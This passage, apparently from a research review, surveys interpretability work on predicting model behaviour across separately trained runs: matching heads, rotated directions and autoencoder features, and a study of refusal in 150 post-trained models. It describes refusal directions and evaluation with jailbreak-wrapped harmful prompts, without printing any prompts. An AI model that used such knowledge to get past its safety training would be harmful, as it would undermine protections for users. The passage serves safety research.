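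Flattening everything at once doesn't isolate the effect of any one head, and the first version of the paper acknowledged that a sign-matching head might just occur alongside other heads that matter more. The revision adds ablations of one head at a time and a gentler method that replaces a head's attention pattern with its average pattern. The effects of single-head ablation were smaller but went in the same directions.

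However, the reversal appears when Li and colleagues sort heads by their behavior on conflict strings, while the forecasts use heads sorted by their behavior on familiar strings. With the familiar-string labels, ablating either type of head tended to lower nesting accuracy. This makes sense because a quarter of the sign-matching heads turn into violation detectors on conflict strings. So the experiment shows that a structure can correlate with a rule across runs and still work against it, but not that the structure used for the forecasts, as measured on familiar strings, works against the rule overall.

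Li and colleagues don't know why sign-matching heads accompany nesting. They reject the idea that these heads are vestigial, because weight decay should prune useless leftovers but makes these heads more common. They suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a useful part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

Flattening all attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only about half a percentage point on average, but this ablation had large effects on conflict strings. Someone who tested only familiar strings might therefore have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter. The correlation between a model's two effects was just 0.24, perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much. Li and colleagues propose that models have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but fail on others. They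 conclude that a negative ablation result on familiar data is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. Testing a claim about refusal would then mean repeating the ablation on the kinds of request where models differ.

### 79 models that turn statements into questions

The revised paper repeats the comparison on a task from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). A model reads a statement and turns it into a yes/no question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, which is the correct rule in English. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main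 clause's auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" As with the parentheses, training included only questions on which the rules agree.

Li and colleagues analysed 79 models with six layers and about 19 million weights each. These models provide a cleaner cross-run test than the parentheses models because they differ essentially only in their seeds. Li and colleagues looked for an attention head in the first three layers that, just before the model writes the question, puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

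Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The published figures imply that about 45 of those 59 (76%) mostly followed the grammatical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one (40%). The AUROC on held-out models was 0.76. The association persisted when Li and colleagues varied the two cutoffs in the definition, though it wasn't statistically significant for every combination.

This time ablation had almost no effect. Averaging the heads' attention patterns changed accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences by 0.2 percentage points and flattening them changed it by −0.7, neither distinguishable from zero. So the heads predict the rule, but these ablations did not detect them supporting or suppressing it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the parentheses models as "a proof of existence" and not a general result.

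A model's behavioural score in this task may depend partly on when training stopped. Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures and found that some runs settled on one rule while others kept fluctuating between the two, even though accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Li and colleagues scored every model after 300,000 training steps. If some of their runs were still fluctuating then, that would limit how well any structure could predict the scores.

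### Prediction as a goal of its own

Li and colleagues conclude that predicting a model's behaviour on unseen inputs is a legitimate aim for interpretability, separate from finding the parts that cause that behaviour. A workshop version, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), argues against the view that only causal intervention can explain what a model does. Their position resembles instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, which holds that the aim of a theory is to predict observations, whether or not the things it describes are real. On this view, the hierarchical head is evidence of the model's algorithm, whether or not the head helps to carry it out.

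They draw an analogy with genetics, where researchers learn a great deal by comparing identical with fraternal twins. Editing a single gene is a more direct intervention, but it can disrupt unrelated processes and so be harder to interpret. The analogy supports observational studies in general, but this one less strongly. Twin studies work because researchers know how much more of their genes identical twins share than fraternal twins do, whereas there is no comparable theory of which internal features two training runs should share.

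Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take the opposing view that interpretability findings need a causal basis to generalise. They sort claims by the evidence each requires, using refusal as an example. If activations in a layer predict whether a model refuses, researchers can say that refusal can be read off that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes refusal, that is evidence that the intervention works under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will hold up against new jailbreaks. Researchers need still stronger evidence to say what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt.

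Li and colleagues' forecasts meet these standards because the researchers claim only an association and test it on held-out models. The objection applies when someone uses the association elsewhere, since a trace is useful only while whatever links it to the algorithm stays in place. Suppose a new training method removed sign-matching heads or deliberately added them. A forecaster who relied on the correlation would expect less nesting if the heads were removed and more if they were added, but the ablations suggest the opposite.

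### Causal features that predict errors

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that causal knowledge improves prediction. The team worked mainly with one finished model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be wrong. The five tasks included naming the country a city is in and judging whether a price lies between two limits. For each task, they made two kinds of unfamiliar input, for example by adding typos, translating the prompt or changing the currency symbol.

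Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, builds on earlier work that had located the part of the activations carrying a key intermediate result. For the city task, this part carries the country. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer and the activations in that part.
2. Run the model on other prompts that it is known to answer correctly, each time overwriting the same part with the recorded activations.
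3. Count how often the model now gives the answer it gave to the new prompt.

Huang and colleagues predict that an answer is right if it nearly always stays the same when the surrounding prompt changes, because it then came from the mechanism that normally produces correct answers. If the answer changes with the surrounding prompt, they predict an error.

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions on eight of the ten kinds of unfamiliar input. In one task the model had to pick out the name that appears only once in a short sentence. When Huang and colleagues replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, the method's AUROC was 0.997. Predictions based on the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer, had an AUROC of 0.767 at best.

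That comparison changes both the method and the features. A fairer test of whether causal features are better is to train the same simple classifier, a linear probe, on activations from different places. In the three tasks about prices, names and cities, probes on the causal features had an average AUROC of about 0.81 on unfamiliar inputs. Probes on the last token of the prompt averaged 0.70, and probes on features with no known causal role averaged 0.68. For one rewording of the names task, however, the features with no known causal role did better than the causal ones.

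The only task that involved refusal was among the weakest for the causal methods. The model had instructions not to discuss Harry Potter, and then had to say which book a passage came from. With longer passages, the model's confidence predicted failures better than counterfactual simulation did (0.931 against 0.860). With a reworded request, simulation predicted them better (0.772 against 0.739), but by less than the variation between repetitions.

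These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the two groups predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which inputs a given model will get wrong, while Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models will follow on the same inputs. A feature can be useful for one prediction and useless for the other. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, a mechanism that every run shares can have strong causal effects but is a poor predictor of which rule each run will follow.

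Huang and colleagues' results support the claim that, within one model, features with a known causal role are usually safer to rely on when inputs change. They don't show that a run with more of a causal feature will behave differently from a run with less. Li and colleagues' results are directly relevant to that question, and the causal role made little visible difference in them, since harmful and helpful heads correlated with nesting about equally well.

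Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) come closer to combining the two approaches in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* They extracted circuits from 48 image classifiers and scored each model on whether its circuit for a class, such as dogs, stays the same across visual styles and differs from its circuits for other classes. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on styles left out of training, against 0.58 for CKA, the activation-based measure that did poorly in several of the BERT comparisons. This suggests that circuits can predict accuracy better than whole layers of activations, at least between models. But the 48 models are all the combinations of four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation, so no two differ only in their seed. Architecture or objective could therefore influence both the circuits and the accuracy.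 Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their ranking of models converges on the true one, but the proof assumes that a more accurate model always has a higher score, which is the claim in question.

Prediction and causal explanation are also less separate in practice than the dispute suggests. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One of its neurons makes the model choose masculine words. An ablation would confirm that the neuron matters, but it couldn't show whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male", because the training data never separates them. Only tests on new sentences that do separate them could show which it is. The sign-matching heads that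 become violation detectors are a real example of this problem, since their behaviour on familiar strings fits more than one description.

Either approach also has to predict behaviour better than easier methods do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

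The organisers of a 2026 competition want to run such comparisons on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues as forerunners. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem and a model that solves it. They must use the model's internals and behaviour to predict whether it will still be right when the problem changes, for instance when a triangle is given different side lengths. The organisers plan to include at least eight models. In their trials with one of these, a probe on the model's activations predicted correctly 58% of the time and a classifier based on its uncertainty did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

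## Finding the same structure in separately trained language models

Li and colleagues could compare heads across their parentheses models because they defined a hierarchical head by its attention pattern, regardless of its position in the network. Every cross-run test needs a definition like this, so that a structural measure means the same thing in every run. Such a definition is harder to give for a neuron or a direction, because a neuron's number doesn't identify its counterpart in another run, and a direction copied from one run may represent something different in another.

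### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part made of neurons. It computes

$$FF(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $x$ is the incoming activation, each row of $W_1$ holds one neuron's incoming weights, each column of $W_2$ holds one neuron's outgoing weights, and $\phi$ is a simple function applied to each neuron separately. If someone swaps two rows of $W_1$, the matching entries of $b_1$ and the matching columns of $W_2$, the output stays the same. Only the numbering has changed. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list this symmetry along with several others. The heads in a layer can also swap places, because the layer just adds up their outputs.

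The residual stream, which is the running activation that every layer reads from and adds to, has a larger symmetry. It can rotate. Suppose it holds only two numbers. In run A, a prompt produces the activation $h = (3, 1)$ and the refusal direction is $r = (1, 0)$, so the projection $h \cdot r$ is 3. Now turn everything by 90 degrees, which sends each point $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$:

$$h' = (-1, 3), \qquad r' = (0, 1), \qquad h' \cdot r' = 3.$$

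The projection and the activation's length, $\sqrt{10}$, haven't changed. Length matters because transformers rescale the activation between layers, often by a method that depends only on its length. If all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream rotate in the same way, run B gives exactly the same answers as run A. But someone who copied the direction $r$ from run A into run B would get $h' \cdot r = -1$, and might conclude that run B represents the prompt as slightly harmless.

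A good part of the apparent difference between runs is a difference of coordinates, but not all of it. Theus and colleagues searched for the reorderings and rotations that best aligned independently trained GPT-2 models, then mixed their weights as Juneja and colleagues did with BERT. They found paths with little or no barrier, whereas reordering alone often leaves one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 runs on 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs, so no renumbering would match the rest. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that ablating the neurons with counterparts significantly worsened the model's predictions.

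### Fifty training runs of Pythia

Much of the work on matching uses the PolyPythias, a suite from van der Wal and colleagues. It adds 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, an open family of English language models. The new runs use nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), which makes ten runs per size with the existing ones. Each run has 154 copies saved during training, so researchers can check whether and when a structure forms. The suite doesn't include larger models because of computing costs.

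The seed affects the initial weights, the order of the data, and the contents of the training sequences, because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. A difference between two PolyPythias models therefore can't be attributed to the initial weights alone.

Training was mostly stable. Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks rose at similar points in every run, with most of the improvement after step 1,000 of 143,000. Agreement between runs on individual answers peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to its final level of about 0.5 by step 10,000, even as the models became more accurate. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models agreed early on because they all chose the same wrong default answer.

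The two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, had spikes in training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. To find out why, van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights of each saved copy with a few statistics and used a statistical model to sort the copies into five states. Normal runs moved through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones. The outliers left the normal path well before their accuracy fell, but a reliable forecast of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method was of little use as an early warning.

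A regression of final accuracy on counts of how long each run spent in each state gave $R^2 = 0.99$ at 410M, where the two outliers supply most of the variation. At the other sizes $R^2$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.75. With ten runs and four counts free to vary, a regression on pure noise would average about 0.44. The outliers could also mislead a cross-run test, because any structure that happened to break in those two runs would correlate with accuracy across the ten, even if it had nothing to do with the task.

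### Matching heads by function

The simplest way round the problem of coordinates is to define a structure by what it does. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tried this on heads that attend to the previous token. Each head's score is the average attention it pays from a token to the one before:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{2,1} + A_{3,2} + \dots + A_{n,n-1}}{n-1},$$

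where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_{t,t-1}$ is the weight that the head gives token $t-1$ when processing token $t$. The score uses only attention weights and token positions, so it is the same however the neurons are numbered or the residual stream is turned. Trott computed it on ten English stories for nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes.

What it means for two runs to have "the same" head is less obvious, and Trott proposes five axes along which a claim about one model might generalise to others:

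| Axis | What the runs have in common | Previous-token heads in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job | All runs have heads with this attention pattern |
| Developmental | It forms at the same point in training | Around step 1,000 |
| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Only loosely |
| Relational | It connects to the same other components | Untested |
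| Configurational | It occupies the same region of weight or activation space | Untested |

Previous-token heads developed at very similar times across seeds. Trott tracked the highest-scoring head in each run through training, and the curves for models of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' location varied much more. In the 14M model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention and did no ablations, so even the functional match is provisional, because a head may attend to the previous token without the model using the result.

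Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split between layers on a task that depends more on meaning, working out which sense of a word is intended. "Lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In the main 14M run, one head in layer 3 put 76% of its attention on the adjective when processing the noun. Across nine other seeds, the head with the most attention to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half and in layer 4 in the rest. In both groups, that attention rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Rivière and Trott describe these runs as having seen identical batches of text, which would make the initial weights responsible for the difference in layer, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, the batches differed too.

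Disabling that head and a neighbour in the main run made the model's representations of the nouns track human judgments of meaning less closely. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this in the other seeds. They also found that the label "disambiguation head" overstated what the head did. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". It was mostly a previous-token head, and in all the original sentences the adjective came directly before the noun. The heads that moved between layers 3 and 4 in the two studies may therefore largely be the same ones. A functional definition is only as specific as the inputs used to establish it, and a cross-run test that used the original sentences would have mostly measured attention to the previous token rather than disambiguation.

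Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched attention heads without specifying a function in advance. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention weights over a set of 100 prompts. They trained 50 runs of each small design and five of each version of GPT-2 small. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of the best match fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. Longer prompts lowered them, so the scores depend partly on the choice of text. Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match, and in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than their neighbours. This instability is a problem for finding a universal circuit, but it is rather promising for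 a cross-run test, which needs structures that vary between runs and have some effect.

### Matching by rotation

Directions require a different approach, because a direction is a list of coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) asked whether a single rotation could translate one run's coordinates into another's. McCann recorded the activations of nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models on the same text, then used the Procrustes method to find the rotation that best fitted one run's activations to those of a reference run.

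Without the rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on the reference run mostly failed to reconstruct the other run's activations. The explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. With the rotation, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and a randomly chosen rotation in 512 dimensions would give about 32.

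Separately trained models differ by more than a rotation, so McCann goes too far in concluding that they compute the same function in different coordinates. If two runs differed only by a rotation, they would give identical answers, leaving no differences for a cross-run test to explain. Yet van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between Pythia seeds. In McCann's own data, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one run and in another was 0.01 to 0.08 across the layers before the rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Explained variance can be high while individual features match poorly, because it mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most, and a feature that matters for refusal may not be one of them.

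McCann also moved steering vectors between runs without rotating them. The three vectors came from contrasting sets of sentences, such as positive and negative ones, and each changed the output of the other runs 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the run it came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and in one passage describes it as a reversal of sign. But the experiment used KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions change and not in which direction, so it doesn't show that a vector for positive sentiment made another model negative. Nor would we expect a reversal if the runs differed by a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, a copied direction would usually be almost perpendicular to the one it was meant to match, so it would push the model in an unrelated direction, which might well disturb its predictions more. McCann recommends rotating the vector first but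 did not test whether a rotated vector has the intended effect.

Runs that share some of their weights are easier to compare. In a small bracket-matching transformer whose runs all shared the same frozen input and output weights, a steering vector for nesting depth worked about equally well in every run. Fine-tuned models that share a pretrained starting point should have a similar advantage, but long training can reduce it. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia run, the coordinates of one layer rotated about half as far as they differ between seeds. An autoencoder trained on one of these checkpoints failed on the other until McCann applied a rotation.

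### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

An alternative is to use a sparse autoencoder to break each run's activations into features, then look for the same features in every run. This assumes that retraining the autoencoder on the same model would produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested that assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the autoencoder's seed and keeping the language model, the data and the data order fixed.

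The features of an autoencoder have no natural order, so comparing two autoencoders means pairing their features up. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Take two features from each autoencoder, with these cosine similarities:

| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

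Matching the most similar pair first would join A1 to B1 and leave A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm joins A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, for a total of 1.65. Each feature has one vector for detecting it in an activation and another for writing it back, and Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once with each kind of vector. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

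Two autoencoders differing only in their random seed, each with about 33,000 features and trained on one layer of the 160M Pythia model, shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Training for longer raised the overlap, and larger autoencoders lowered it. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer type used in most of the tests. Many of the unmatched features still had a clear interpretation, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. According to a blog post by the researchers' group, EleutherAI, matching features between autoencoders of the larger size takes eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory.

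All of this variation comes from the autoencoders, since the language model never changed. In a cross-run test, it would look like variation between models. Suppose all twenty runs have a feature, but the autoencoder trained on each run has only a 50% chance of finding it. About ten runs would appear to lack the feature, and its measured correlation with behaviour would be close to zero even if the feature's strength determined the behaviour.

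Autoencoders that start from the same random weights can also produce matches that have little to do with the models. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models started from the same weights, which probably inflated the matches another team had found between layers. A shared starting point might also explain an oddity in McCann's results. Before any rotation, at least 99% of features in the middle layers had a counterpart in another run with a similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. If the coordinates really differ by a random rotation, the features' directions should differ too, and the best match among the roughly 4,000 features of such an autoencoder would have a similarity of around 0.2.

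### Matching subspaces

Some of the disagreement between autoencoders may come from the choice of axes, as in the two-dimensional example. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of one GPT-2 model and counted how often each feature reappeared. About half the features appeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. These unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

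An autoencoder's unstable features rarely reappeared individually in another autoencoder, but the subspace they spanned together closely approximated the subspace spanned by the other's unstable features. The effective dimension of this subspace was about 60% of that of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length on average. The similarity is therefore less surprising than it would be for a subspace of only a few dimensions.

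Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. This shows that having several equivalent sets of directions is enough to make features unstable, but not that it causes all the unstable features in GPT-2.

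Retraining autoencoders with different seeds also exposes features that only look meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, most of the stable features disappeared. An automatic system for explaining features could still give many of the random model's features high scores. But as with Paulo and Belrose, only the autoencoder's seed varied, so these experiments don't test whether separately trained language models share such subspaces. Testing that would require aligning the models' coordinates first.

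### Measures that keep their meaning across runs

Researchers can avoid the coordinate problem by finding the structure anew in each run and then computing a quantity that rotation leaves unchanged. The projection of an activation $h$ onto a direction $r$ found in the same run is one such quantity, because $(Rh)\cdot(Rr) = h \cdot r$ for any rotation $R$. For a subspace, if the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the share of the activation's squared length inside the subspace is $\lVert U^\top h\rVert^2 / \lVert h \rVert^2$, which is the same for any choice of these vectors.

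| Structure | Measure for each run | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered neuron | How often neuron 347 fires | A shared starting point, or a matched partner |
| Head defined by function | Highest previous-token score of any head | Inputs that isolate the function |
| Direction found in each run | Gap between two kinds of prompt along it, relative to the spread | The same prompts and selection rule |
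| Direction copied from another run | Projection onto it | A rotation, and a check that it still works |
| Autoencoder feature | How often it fires | Matching, and several autoencoders per run |
| Subspace found in each run | Share of the activation inside it | The same rule for choosing its size |

The gap along a direction must be measured relative to the spread because runs can also differ in the overall size of their activations. For a refusal direction, the test would compute the direction separately for each run and measure the gap along it in this way.

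Taking the highest score of any head also has a weakness. A run with one head scoring 0.8 ranks higher by the maximum than a run with two heads scoring 0.5 each, but lower by the sum. Either measure is reasonable, but choosing between them after seeing the behaviour would make a chance correlation easier to find. Defining a head by its effect on the behaviour of interest has a similar problem, because it builds the correlation into the measure.

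The claims that replicate best across Pythia runs are about function and timing, for example that a head attending to the previous token forms at around step 1,000. A claim that this head is head 2 in layer 3 describes only one set of weights. But a regularity that holds in every run can't explain why the runs behave differently, as with head A in the table of invented refusal rates. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of a small model and found their large-scale structure strikingly similar, though one feature, related to spacing, developed through different stages in different seeds. The paper notes "some tension" between wanting universality and wanting to detect meaningful differences.

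## Refusal in models from 75 pretraining runs

Refusal is a good test case for this tension because all the runs could share a structure that produces refusal and still differ in which requests they refuse. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in 13 models in 2024, but those models were too varied to test this. Chang and colleagues knew of no study that had compared refusal across pretraining runs on the same data, and carried one out in 2026.

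### One direction or several

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two of the later revisions to the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, read at the tokens after it. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past its safety training, has stopped it from refusing.

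*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives some support to both sides. The directions for its 11 kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Removing the direction for safety refusals mostly ended those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found therefore seems to control safety refusals more than refusal in general.

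Post-training seems to create most of this direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examined successive versions of OLMo, an open language model. Ablating the direction had a negligible effect in the base model, which has only had pretraining and hardly refuses anyway. A working direction was present after supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage in which a model imitates example answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the finished direction with its closest precursor in the base model and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

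Models from different pretraining runs don't refuse the same prompts, even when they have the same post-training. This may be surprising if post-training builds the direction nearly from scratch.

### The DataDecide models

The pretraining runs come from DataDecide, which Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025 to study how well small experiments can rank pretraining datasets. It covers 25 data recipes, each consisting of a source dataset and choices about how to filter, deduplicate and mix it. Each recipe has three models with 1 billion parameters, which were trained on 100 billion tokens each and differ only in their pretraining seed. PolyPythias has more runs on a single dataset, but DataDecide lets researchers compare the effect of changing the seed with the effect of changing the data.

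Chang and colleagues applied the same post-training to each of the 75 base models twice, once with each of two seeds, producing 150 models. The post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, 110,800 of them about safety, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

Each model answered 3,212 prompts from public benchmarks, 20 times per prompt. Every prompt wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak. Another language model, WildGuard, labeled which answers were refusals. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals.

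The 3,212 rates make up a model's profile, and the main analysis correlates the profiles of two models. This correlation depends on which prompts a model answers more often than others, not on how often it answers overall. Suppose model X has non-refusal rates of 10, 30, 60 and 80% on four prompts. Model Y, with rates of 20, 40, 70 and 90%, refuses less than X but has a correlation of 1 with it. Model Z, with rates of 80, 60, 30 and 10%, has the same average as X but a correlation of −1 with it.

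Each rate comes from only 20 answers, so chance would keep the correlation between even two identical models below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this using the agreement between each model's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. In one set of twelve models, the correction raised the average correlation between copies of the same run from 0.930 to 0.984.

### The pretraining run matters more than its data

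The table shows the average corrected correlation for three kinds of pair. All the models had the same safety training.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The least similar pair from a single run correlated at 0.966, while the most similar pair from two runs on the same data reached only 0.857. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the seed.

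Even the lowest figure in the table is high, because all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and to answer the most effective jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues could remove this shared part for 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 300 requests with 91 templates, by estimating the average effect of each request and each template and subtracting both. The remaining variation correlated at 0.946 between copies of one run but at only 0.421 between runs on the same data.

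A model's refusal profile is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. For every model post-trained with one seed, the closest match among the 75 models post-trained with the other seed came from the same pretraining run. A random 50 prompts were enough to find the correct match 98% of the time. Runs also differ in which weaknesses an evaluator would find. When a model answered a prompt at least 90% of the time, the other model from the same run also did so in 75% of cases, compared with 61% for a model from another run on the same data.

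WildGuard often mislabelled refusals as answers, which is a reason for caution about these numbers. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but Chang and colleagues estimate 28% after checking a sample of its labels by hand. Copies of one run tend to give nearly identical responses, so WildGuard could mislabel them in the same way and make the copies look too similar. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing WildGuard's labels. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.156 with their labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 with WildGuard's on the same responses. So the gap is unlikely to be an artefact of WildGuard's errors, though its size is less certain than the table suggests.

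The finding that data matters little also depends on which datasets were compared. Many of the 25 recipes are filtered versions or mixtures of the same few web datasets. One recipe, which kept only the 3% of documents that a quality classifier scored highest, correlated with the others at just 0.647. More unusual data might therefore have a larger effect.

Safety data also affects refusal. When Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets, the gap in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs was almost unchanged, at 0.178. But two copies of one pretraining run correlated at only 0.558 when trained on different safety data, far below the 0.811 for different runs trained on the same safety data. Nearly all of this drop came from prompts in one benchmark, whose associated training examples were among those removed. The pretraining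 run therefore dominates only when post-training is the same.

### How often a model refuses

The data recipe matters more for how often a model refuses. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates into three parts, after correcting for the judge's errors:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
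| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The overall rate and the profile can lead to different conclusions because they measure different things, as with models X and Y. If a dataset makes models slightly more likely to answer every prompt, the average rises while the ranking of the prompts stays the same. A new pretraining run mainly changes which prompts succeed, and much of that change cancels out in the average. Post-training seeds barely changed the profiles, but they account for about a fifth of the variance in the overall rate.

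The order of the three shares is uncertain, as the wide intervals suggest. With a different judge, the pretraining run had the largest share (49%) and the data recipe the smallest (23%). On harmless prompts, the run accounted for 72%.

The differences in refusal rate are small in absolute terms, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between runs on the same data, and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Someone who compared two data recipes using one model from each would rank them in the wrong order about 23% of the time, judged against the average rates of all six models per recipe.

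### Repeating a run with the same seed

Copies of a single run agree more closely than models from runs with different seeds, and sharing a seed, which fixes the initial weights and data order, accounts for less than a fifth of the difference. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one DataDecide run twice more with its original seed, which reproduced the initial weights exactly. After post-training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average. In the same data recipe, models from runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814, and copies of a single run at 0.985.

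The cause is hardware nondeterminism, which Summers and Dinneen had found to affect image classifiers about as much as a new seed does. In a short trial with three runs from the same seed, most of the weight tables already differed slightly after the first training step. By the end of full pretraining, the repeat with the same seed had weights 94% as far from the original's as a run with a different seed did.

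Two more runs each combined the initial weights of one DataDecide run with the data order of another. Models correlated at 0.822 whether they shared only their initial weights or only their data order, and at 0.823 when they shared neither.

Only one seed was repeated, and the small advantage of reusing it may not be general. Ordinary pairs of runs in that recipe ranged from 0.793 to 0.833, and on harmless prompts the runs with the same seed were less alike than runs with different seeds. Still, training again with the same seed clearly produces a different model, so a researcher who wants to study a particular run later needs to keep its weights.

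### The refusal direction in three runs

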